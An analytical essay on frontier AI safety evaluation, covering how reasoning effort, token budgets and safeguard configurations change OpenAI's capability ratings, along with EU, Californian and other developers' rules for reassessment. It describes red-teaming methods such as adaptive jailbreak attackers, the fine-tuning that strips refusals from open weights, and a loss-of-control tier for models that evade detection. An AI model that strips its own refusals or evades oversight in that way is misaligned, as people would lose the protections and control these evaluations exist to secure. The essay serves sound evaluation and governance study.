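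OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 Pro in biology show how much the setting can matter. The first two rows below come from the GPT-5.5 card, and the scores in the last two come from the August card for GPT-5.6:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Threshold in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Below 80%, excluding refusals | 81.67% | 80% |
| General biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% | 30 points above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 30.97% |
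| Designing DNA that binds to given proteins | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |
| Picking out the one working protein binder in five | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |

On tacit knowledge, Pro narrowly crossed a threshold that the standard setting had missed. It scored 81.67%, or 49 of 60 questions right, and the threshold is 48. The biochemistry result is more striking because turning on Pro added 6.94 points, about five times the 1.35 points gained by moving to a new version of the model, from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5.

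These results did not affect the biology rating. GPT-5.5 was already rated High, and both settings scored far below OpenAI's thresholds on the two design tests. But the results do show that standard scores are not always "strong proxies" for Pro scores. They predicted Pro's performance well on the protein test but poorly in biochemistry, and OpenAI had to run both tests to find that out.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI did not run its hacking puzzles on GPT-5.5 Pro because the standard model had already reached the top of the scale. It did run CVE-Bench, the web application test, on both. To test whether GPT-5.5 was Critical, it used a research harness that could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel over several days. This is probably more computation than a Pro subscriber gets for one answer, so the finding that GPT-5.5 was below Critical is much stronger evidence about Pro than the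 same finding from a standard chat would be.

### A fast model rated at an effort it didn't use

OpenAI's fast models did not get a High rating until May 5, 2026. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in either biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore had not treated GPT-5.2 Instant, the default model for free users from December, as High in either category.

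OpenAI based GPT-5.5 Instant's cybersecurity rating on tests at "xhigh" reasoning effort, although it deployed the model at a low effort. At xhigh, the model passed 10 of 13 cyber range scenarios, compared with 9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 12 for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI rated it High because its results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which already had that rating.

A fair objection is that this rating describes a product nobody could buy. OpenAI sets the effort on its own servers, so someone chatting with GPT-5.5 Instant could not raise it to xhigh. The model may have been much less capable as deployed, but OpenAI published no low-effort cyber scores that would show how much. Rating it High also meant adding monitoring and blocking to a product for everyday questions, and these safeguards inevitably catch some harmless questions.

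There are better reasons to rate the model at its strongest setting. Anyone who stole the weights could run them at any effort, and a High rating is what obliges OpenAI to protect the weights properly. OpenAI can also raise the effort at any time without further training, which would make a rating based on low effort out of date. It showed how easily a product's effort can change when it merged instant answers and deeper reasoning in August, although that was with a different model.

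OpenAI handled self-improvement less carefully. It says in the Instant card that evaluations of final checkpoints showed no plausible chance of reaching High, but later says that it did not run the self-improvement tests because GPT-5.5 Instant was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of general intelligence. The first statement is almost identical to one in the card for GPT-5.5, on which OpenAI did run the self-improvement tests. OpenAI may have meant the general intelligence tests, or it may have copied the sentence. The conclusion is plausible either way, since GPT-5.5 Thinking was itself below High, but OpenAI explains the basis for it only in the later statement.

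### Low effort for safety, high effort for capability

In the August card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said its policy is to test safety at the lowest effort setting and capability at the highest. The safety tests are meant to show what ordinary users experience, and the capability tests are meant to show what the most determined user could obtain.

Safety tests at low effort can reveal problems that high-effort tests might miss. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 96.7% of responses from the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant followed OpenAI's policy, compared with 90.1% from August's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that the decline was statistically significant, but it saw no increase in undesirable responses in live trials. If Sol does better on such conversations when it reasons for longer, a card with only high-effort results would not have shown a problem in the setting most people use.

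The Preparedness Framework is mainly about attackers, and an attacker would probably choose the highest effort. Under this policy, OpenAI has measured what the model can do at that setting, but perhaps not how often it refuses. The August card includes separate refusal tests for biology and cybersecurity, but OpenAI does not say whether it counts them as safety tests. If it does, it would have run them at the lowest effort.

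If refusals become more reliable with effort, low-effort results understate the protection at higher settings, and there is little to worry about. OpenAI argues that reasoning helps models apply its safety policies, and gpt-5-thinking resisted jailbreaks better than gpt-5-main. But those two models had different weights, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of effort. More reasoning might also help a model justify answering a cleverly disguised request. OpenAI could settle this by running the same refusal tests at the lowest and highest effort settings.

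OpenAI also describes the high-effort results in two incompatible ways. Early in the August card, it writes that testing at maximum effort gives "an upper bound of capabilities", but later it calls its evaluations "a lower bound for potential capabilities". The second description is accurate, because testing at maximum effort doesn't limit what someone could do with more time or better software.

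OpenAI warned that scores can also change with verbosity, the setting that governs how long answers are. It ran GPT-5's preparedness tests at the highest verbosity it had trained into the model, above the "high" option available to developers. The company's launch announcement reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified at medium verbosity, so that score and the one in the system card come from the same model in two configurations.

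### How many tokens?

An agent's capability also depends on how many tokens, or short pieces of text, it may read and write before an evaluator stops it. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, it allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow hacking tasks and 100 million on its cyber ranges. Performance was still improving at both limits, and the institute concluded that higher limits would improve it further.

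One of the ranges simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. That gives only a very rough estimate of the true success rate, but if the rate is 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so ten could use up to a billion.

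If scores keep rising with the token budget, "maximum effort" has no fixed meaning. Finding that a model's capability is below the threshold with a budget of 100 million tokens doesn't establish that the same weights would be below it with a billion.

The size of the risk depends on how quickly the score rises with the token budget. Suppose a model scores 40 with 10 million tokens and 45 with 100 million, and the threshold is 54. If it continues to gain five points for every tenfold increase, it will reach the threshold at about 6.3 billion tokens, 63 times the largest tested budget. A government might pay for that, but a lone criminal probably wouldn't. If the model instead gained nine points from the next tenfold increase, a billion tokens would be enough. Evaluators could distinguish these cases by testing at three or four budgets, but not by testing at only one.

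More tokens may also stop helping. In OpenAI's multi-day search for flaws in well-defended software, GPT-5.5 produced many promising leads but no complete attack. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into a working exploit, rather than to too narrow a search. If that is right, running more searches in parallel would have produced more leads without bringing the model much closer to Critical.

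Cost limits the token budget an attacker can realistically use, and it can fall quickly. Irregular found that the average cost per success on its long hacking scenarios was 2.7 times lower with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. That drop came from a better model, but a price cut on an existing model would also let an attacker buy more attempts, with no change to the weights or the published rating. OpenAI could make its "below" verdicts easier to check by publishing the token budget behind each one and its approximate cost.

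## Is the rated model the one with safeguards or the one without?

OpenAI's capability ratings mostly describe a model without its safeguards, so the evidence often comes from a version that ordinary customers can't buy. OpenAI's findings about the safeguards hold only for the configuration it tested. Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone can download and retrain them, and OpenAI can't keep any safeguard in place.

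### Why OpenAI stopped rating the protected model

On the 2023 scorecard, each category had a pre-mitigation and a post-mitigation rating, both produced by the same tests. Suppose a model without refusals gets 80% of a set of dangerous questions right, and the released version gets 5% because it declines nearly all of them. The lower score would have counted in favour of release, but it measures only what happens when a user asks each question once and gives up if the model refuses. If a model refuses 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will answer at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

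OpenAI now uses tests better suited to safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, it used automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several turns. The attackers get n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

The old scorecard graded the product with its safeguards in place. Now the public gets only a summary of an internal Safeguards Report. Two products can both pass with very different amounts of protection, and no published grade would show the difference.

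The tested version also varies within the Astra card, and none of the versions described here is the one ChatGPT subscribers get. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests on the model with its trained refusals but without the classifiers that protect the deployed product. For the High threshold in biology, it tested a model that refuses and then adjusted the scores. For the Critical threshold, it also tested a helpful-only version.

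### How should a refusal count?

Evaluators can score a refused question in three ways. Suppose a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right. Its score is then

- (1 − r)a if refusals count as wrong,
- a if evaluators leave them out,
- (1 − r)a + r if refusals count as right.

OpenAI publishes two scores for each test, and readers can use them to calculate Astra's score with refused questions excluded, which is how SecureBio reports its own results.

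| Test for High in biology | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Published lab protocols | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Only the tacit knowledge result depends on the method. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and refused 16, so it would have needed to get ten of those 16 right to reach the threshold of 48. Guessing among the four options would get it about four right. If it did as well on the refused questions as on the rest, it would get about 14 right. Astra therefore probably reaches the threshold, unless the refused questions are much harder for it, which they could be, since they are presumably more dangerous. A helpful-only version could have answered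 them, but OpenAI gives only the two scores for this test.

Counting every refusal as correct gives good support for a "below" verdict. Astra scores under 54% on published protocols even with this adjustment, so answering the questions it refused could not have raised its score above 54%. The adjusted score is poor evidence that a model has reached a threshold, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. The adjustment also distorts comparisons over time. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training.

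Astra's High rating didn't depend on any of this. The model cleared two of the four thresholds even with its refusals counted as wrong, and OpenAI was treating the rating as a precaution anyway.

### Is a helpful-only version a fair stand-in?

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes making a helpful-only version of the model by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards compliance with unsafe prompts. OpenAI had used the same process for ChatGPT agent. The helpful-only version has different weights from the released model, so a rating based on it applies to the released model only if that model, without its refusals, would be no more capable.

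Wallace and colleagues found some evidence for this premise in their study of gpt-oss, where the extra training could bring refusals close to zero while preserving scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But a model could keep its score on short science questions and still get worse at a long design task. If that happened, the helpful-only version's results would make the released model look less dangerous than it is. A better check is to run both versions on dangerous-capability tests that the ordinary version doesn't refuse.

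OpenAI's Critical tests of Astra come close to such a check. The helpful-only version did slightly better than the ordinary one on the coronavirus and viral evolution tests, and slightly worse on the human protein test. If the extra training had seriously damaged the model, it would probably have done worse on all three. On each test, the two versions' scores differed by at most a quarter of the distance between the better score and the threshold.

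OpenAI uses whichever result is nearer the threshold, which is cautious when it rates a model below that threshold. If both versions are equally capable and their scores vary independently around the true value with a standard deviation of σ, the higher score will exceed the true value by about 0.56σ on average. That margin could be too small for a model close to a threshold, and OpenAI would then need to test both versions repeatedly.

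### One checkpoint, several configurations

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much safeguards can vary around one model. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30. It received updated configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its summary on December 2.

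All the variants shared one checkpoint, but their refusal rates on the task about DNA orders ranged from 0% to 100%, and each rate measures something different:

| Configuration | Requests refused | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full production safeguards | 100% | The protection around an ordinary user |
| Biological classifiers off, early version | 2.1% | The model's own refusals before the correction |
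| Biological classifiers off, updated version | 100% | The model's own refusals after the correction |
| Railfree (helpful-only) | 0% | Confirms that capability tests will run without refusals |

The 2.1% was notable because earlier checkpoints, including GPT-6 Astra's, had refused every request on this task with the classifiers off. In some cases the new model replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepted that this can reduce the direct risk, but warned that the help might still apply to a harmful sequence.

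A tester with access only to the production version would have recorded 100% throughout and missed the problem. Ordinary users were still protected, but by one layer instead of the two OpenAI had intended. Suppose the classifiers miss one dangerous request in 100. If the model refuses 2.1% of those it receives, about one dangerous request in 100 gets a harmful answer. If it refuses 98%, only one in 5,000 does. This assumes the layers fail independently, which is optimistic because a well-disguised request may get past both.

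OpenAI supplied the corrected version within a week of the preliminary findings, which is a good argument for testing before release. However, the second result is weaker evidence than the first because OpenAI already knew which test the model had failed. A correction aimed at that task could leave similar requests unprotected. The correction may instead have restored a safeguard layer that was missing by accident, in which case the improvement would be broader.

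Four of the variants had similar capability scores, between about 59% and 62%, on SecureBio's virology test after SecureBio excluded refusals. An evaluator could reasonably apply that result to any configuration of the checkpoint, but the refusal results apply only to the configuration that produced them.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an earlier, similar contrast. The railfree version of the model set a new high score on the DNA task, while the launch candidate refused it outright. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter for the whole assessment, so those results can't show how well the filter worked. SecureBio's principles for model assessment commit it to disclosing which configurations it could use for each evaluation. Without that information, a reader could easily assume that a result for the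 model alone also applies to the product.

### Trusted access

OpenAI also sells different configurations of the same model to different people. It planned to give advanced cybersecurity access to Astra to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted users. But it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Astra therefore has at least three levels of restriction, and the user's account determines which one applies.

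A single safeguard score is harder to interpret when some users are allowed more help than others. OpenAI reported before launch that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A defender with permission to look for unknown flaws should be able to get help with some work that an ordinary user can't, so the refusal rate for one group won't hold for the other.

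The capability rating is easier to apply. OpenAI's published Astra benchmark results came from a model with Daybreak Blue access, so some customers could use something close to the rated version. OpenAI may be moving toward similar access in biology. SecureBio pointed out that OpenAI could disable its classifiers for trusted users, and OpenAI lists trust-based access among the safeguards for its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-6. For a vetted biologist with the classifiers off, the model's own refusals might be the main automatic protection left. If OpenAI had launched the early configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra, such a user would have met almost no refusals on the DNA task.

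Whether loosened access is safe depends on how users are vetted as well as on the model. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes stolen accounts and trusted users who go beyond their approved work. If 10,000 people had this access and attackers took over one account in 1,000, attackers would control ten accounts with the loosened version. A test of the model can't measure that risk, so OpenAI's verdict on the safeguards has to cover account security and monitoring too.

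### gpt-oss and what others could make of it

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Once people had downloaded copies, OpenAI could not add protections to those copies or recall them. The larger model scored zero on a test of long answers about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The zero was therefore almost useless for predicting what someone could do with the released model, although it was an accurate score for the model as OpenAI uploaded it.

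OpenAI found the ordinary gpt-oss-120b below its indicative thresholds for High in all three Tracked Categories. It then asked whether an attacker could train the model to reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI simulated an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They left out the third category, self-improvement, because they considered the model far from High in it and thought a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

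For biology, the researchers removed the model's refusals, trained it to use a web browser and added specialist training material, including laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors for the model to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles and gave it a terminal and a browser.

The biology training worked much better than the cyber training. Most of the gain in biology came from browsing and from the model no longer refusing. Even so, the model scored below the expert baseline on debugging published protocols, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, tacit knowledge, by a single point. In the model card, o3 is ahead on that test too. The study's results come from a near-final checkpoint and the card's from the release version, and that difference can easily erase a one-point lead.

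In cybersecurity, the training made little measurable difference. The original model already answered every cyber question, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Many of its failures came from general problems, such as mismanaging time or giving up on a good approach. No version completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to improve the model's performance, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model was below High in both categories.

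"Worst case" overstates these results. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, and that their harness was simple, with no subagents. They also acknowledge that an attacker might gain by restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining.

A bigger problem is that the biology verdict on gpt-oss relies heavily on the comparison with o3, which was below High. But 19 days earlier, as a precaution, OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a close relative of o3, as High in biology. If that precaution was reasonable for a product OpenAI could monitor and switch off, it was at least as reasonable for weights OpenAI could never recall. A High rating would have had much greater consequences for gpt-oss, though, because it would probably have prevented the release, whereas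 ChatGPT agent only needed stronger safeguards.

OpenAI also argued that the release added little to what attackers already had. On most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to gpt-oss. OpenAI had not fine-tuned those rival models, so it probably underestimated them, which strengthens the argument. But every company can make the same argument in turn. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach High or Critical. A developer therefore has to compare each model with the threshold as well as with its rivals.

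Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) to comment on the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) published its account in October, under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of its six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other. But OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

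METR also identified a gap in OpenAI's choice of simulated attacker. A biology company with more money than that attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case, although the High threshold concerns help for novices, who could download the improved model without doing any training.

OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to explain what would make a model High. METR thought the published-protocols test was especially important because o3 had passed the expert baseline on the other three biology tests METR considered. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them with METR. Its 2026 cards give a threshold for each biology test, but the scores alone don't determine the rating, so outsiders still can't calculate how much more capable a retrained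 gpt-oss would have to be for OpenAI to rate it High.

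## Do laws and other developers rate the same unit?

Laws and other developers do not rate the same unit. European law groups many versions under one model, but developers who follow its code of practice must reassess that model when its tools or computing budget change materially. California requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, and mostly lets the developer decide what counts as substantial. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have measured change mainly by the amount of training since the last assessment. The European code has the most detailed conditions for relying on an earlier assessment.

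### One model, many versions

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system, such as a product built on the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that if one company develops a model and another builds it into a product, the first is responsible for the model and the second for the system. The strictest model rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

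A developer can contest that presumption, but not by arguing that its safeguards work. OpenAI's capability ratings also don't take safeguards into account. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the level that counts as most advanced rises as models improve, while OpenAI's High threshold changes only when the company rewrites it.

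The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run. Everything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after launch, belongs to the same model. The July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore one model in Europe if they came from the same run. GPT-6 Luna might also be the same model as GPT-6 Astra, because the Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to separate models. That depends on whether Luna had its own large pretraining run, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

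Versions that count as one model may still need separate tests. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary way to comply with the Act, defines "model" to include a model's most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A developer must consider the risk from all of these together, but when it compares two models, it must compare single versions.

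A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this limit never applies to the original developer. If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, another company could use up to 10²⁵ on fine-tuning without taking on those obligations. The limit spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger because enhancements after pretraining usually use far less computation than that.

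### When Europe lets a developer rely on an earlier assessment

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as signatories. Under the Code, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer has to decide this separately for each risk, so a model might qualify in biology but not in cybersecurity.

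The reference model must meet three conditions of its own:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication on July 10, 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

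The new model must then meet all three conditions in this table, which also shows the transfer premise closest to each one (sameness, dominance, small change or proxy).

| Condition for the new model | Nearest transfer premise |
|---|---|
| Having identified the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about than with the reference model | None, because the premises compare capability and not routes to harm |
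| On relevant, lightweight, state-of-the-art benchmarks, all its scores are equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk | Dominance, with an exception for small changes. Short benchmarks also have to serve as a proxy for dangerous capability |
| There are no known differences, such as in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is materially higher | A weak form of sameness |

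Samwald and colleagues also require a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete whatever it skipped.

These conditions require more than the arguments OpenAI has often relied on. The Code requires both an argument about what has changed and comparable scores, but for o1 OpenAI gave only the argument. The wording leaves some doubt about which benchmarks a developer must use. In *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition (Zacherl, 2025), the benchmarks must measure both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The official text, which prevails, requires only "relevant" benchmarks. A developer that ran only general ones would be relying on a proxy, although it would be hard to argue that a hacking test is irrelevant to the risk of cyberattacks.

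Whether GPT-6 Luna's October 2026 update meets the benchmark condition in cybersecurity can depend on the choice of reference model. The update scored about 14 points higher than September's Luna at finding browser flaws. If the test settings were the same, it fails the condition with September's Luna as the reference, unless OpenAI can show that the gain was minor and did not materially increase the risk. But September's GPT-6 Sol scored well above the updated Luna on both that test and ExploitBench, so the update passes on both with Sol as the reference. The Code does not require the reference to be the model most closely related to the new one.

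That flexibility is defensible, because if Sol's risks are acceptable, a weaker model with equally good safeguards should be acceptable too. But OpenAI gave the updated Luna to people on free plans, and Samwald and colleagues list the number of users among the sources of risk. OpenAI would therefore have to consider that wider access when judging whether Luna's safeguards are equally good, even if Luna scored lower than Sol on every test.

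A model can be an acceptable reference under the Code even if it reaches one of OpenAI's capability thresholds. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is Critical in cybersecurity but could serve as a reference if its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. A verdict carried over from a reference to a new model therefore applies to the risk with safeguards in place and does not show that the new model lacks a dangerous capability. The Code also does not clearly prevent developers from using each newly approved model as the reference for the next, so minor gains could add up unnoticed.

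Similarly safe status lets a developer skip independent outside evaluations, ongoing access for outside researchers, some scheduled reports and a public summary. The developer must still assess the model before launch, but need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate".

### What triggers a new assessment under the Code

Under the Code, a developer must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Samwald and colleagues say that further post-training, additional tools and more computation at the time of use could undermine that case. New uses of the model and better test methods can also undermine it. A developer that deliberately makes such a change and plans to release it must finish the new assessment before the release.

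These triggers cover nearly every difference between tested and released versions that has complicated OpenAI's ratings. The late post-training of o1, the browser added to deep research and the extra computation in GPT-5.5 Pro would all be reasons to check whether an existing assessment still held. They would not automatically require a new assessment, because the change must be material and the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

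The Code also requires tests to match the tools and software the developer plans or is considering for the model, and the skills of likely attackers. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues formally covers models, not systems, but in practice a developer has to test the model in something like the product.

### California's law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European figure. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would become a frontier model if another 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning brought its total to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

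A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they decide what qualifies. It also has no conditions like Europe's for relying on an earlier assessment, so a developer could reuse old results in a new report, provided it did not misrepresent them.

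A computing threshold would have simplified the dispute over whether GPT-4.1 was a "frontier" model. Under either law, the answer would have depended first on how much computation was used to train it, not on whether OpenAI had a better model. However, outsiders usually can't check that amount, and a small model can be dangerous without reaching the threshold.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its public response to both laws. It covers frontier models under California law and models with systemic risk under European law. Its assessment process applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on computing thresholds and can apply earlier, as it did to Astra during development.

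The two frameworks have similar capability levels but different categories. In biology and cybersecurity, Tiers 2 and 3 of the governance framework closely follow the definitions of High and Critical. The governance framework places self-improvement within a broader category, loss of control. Tier 2 of that category describes a model that can do sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, so GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating in self-improvement isn't enough to determine its loss-of-control tier. The governance framework also covers harmful manipulation, which none of today's Tracked Categories covers, and sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

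On updates, OpenAI describes its duties a little more narrowly than the Code does:

| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of a material change in the model | Further post-training, additional tools, more computation when in use | Further post-training |
| Changes in how products use the model | Any material change can be grounds for an update | An update may follow if the change materially increases risk |
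| Six-monthly reports on the most capable models | The developer provides an update, with three exceptions | OpenAI decides whether to update, with similar exceptions |
| The exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |
| Lighter tests between full assessments | The developer runs them at suitable points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

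Some of these differences may only reflect loose summarizing, since OpenAI presents the document as the public summary of a fuller European framework and does not mean its examples to be complete. But the last two differences could matter. If OpenAI gave an unchanged model new tools, the model's capabilities in a narrow sense would be the same, and a reader of the public version could conclude that no six-monthly update was due. Under the Code, the new tools would rule out that exception.

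OpenAI's governance framework uses the "similarly safe or safer" conditions only once, as a reason to skip a six-monthly update. It contains nothing like the Preparedness Framework's footnote 6 on derived models, and it doesn't specify when a modified model needs a new Californian report. The closest it comes is listing the release of an updated model as one possible trigger for lighter tests.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

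Anthropic's October 2024 policy compared each new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. It required a new assessment if automated tests in risky areas showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Because the comparison point stayed fixed between assessments, small gains added up. If three successive updates each multiplied effective compute by 1.6, the total increase would be about 4.1 times, so the third update would trigger an assessment even though none reached a factor of four alone.

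In August 2025, Anthropic used this rule for Claude Opus 4.1. It judged that the model met neither criterion relative to Claude Opus 4, so the policy required no new comprehensive assessment. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway and kept the same level of protection, ASL-3. Keeping ASL-3 was the safe part of the decision, but Anthropic needed evidence to conclude that Opus 4.1, like its predecessor, did not need the next level up.

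Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models on a schedule, after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Between tests, the last result effectively still applied. Both companies have since revised their policies, but the two rules have different strengths. A schedule is easy to follow and catches slow change, while a capability trigger can catch a sudden jump if the developer runs the tests that would reveal it.

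A developer can also rate its model based on verdicts about other companies' models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers following the European code, notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all treated them as possibly having reached a dangerous level in biology. Under the template, a developer presumes that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks has also reached that level, unless better evidence emerges. Similar scores are proxy evidence, but the template uses them only to conclude that a model is "at or above" the level, where a mistake is less serious.

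### The rules side by side

| Rule | Unit | Trigger for re-assessment | Can a verdict carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Mostly the model with the best available tools, with safeguards judged for each deployment | A new frontier model, or a significant change in capability or deployment | Yes. A model derived from one below High ordinarily needs no extra measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain |
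| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | All versions from one large pretraining run, but single versions in comparisons | A material change in capability, tendencies, tools or use | Yes, for each risk, if benchmark scores are no higher and no known difference materially raises the risk |
| California's SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ operations, including later training | A new or substantially modified model | The law sets no conditions |
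| OpenAI's governance framework | Models covered by either law | For European models, a material change that undermines the case for accepting the risk | Yes, on the Code's conditions, to skip a six-monthly update |
| Anthropic's policy as applied in August 2025 | A new model compared with the last one fully assessed | A fourfold gain in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Yes, if neither has happened |
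| Google DeepMind's 2024 framework | A model at a point in its development | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | In effect, until the next test is due |

### Dots under European and Californian rules

OpenAI reused two of GPT-6 Astra's ratings for dots, its always-on agents, and reported no new capability tests. European and Californian rules would have treated that decision differently.

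California law probably did not require a new transparency report for dots, so OpenAI probably exceeded its legal duty by publishing an appendix on it. OpenAI had already published Astra's card, and a new harness is not obviously a modified version of the model. OpenAI could count it as one under its own criteria, but the law does not clearly require that.

Assuming OpenAI offered dots in Europe, the Code would have required more of it. New tools and longer working times can require an updated report, and if these changes were material, OpenAI would have had to complete the assessment before launch. It could have reused much of its cybersecurity evidence, because its tests of Astra resembled the way dots work. Reusing its biology evidence would have been harder, because the Code requires tests with tools and software equivalent to those in the planned product, and OpenAI has published no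 biology results from the dots harness.

OpenAI might instead have argued that dots were similarly safe to Astra in biology. It would have needed benchmark scores for dots no higher than Astra's, and an explanation of why an agent that can place orders and follow them up for weeks doesn't create a materially different route to harm. OpenAI may have made this case in its confidential report to the AI Office, but the appendix contains no such comparison, so the public can't tell whether dots would have met the European conditions.
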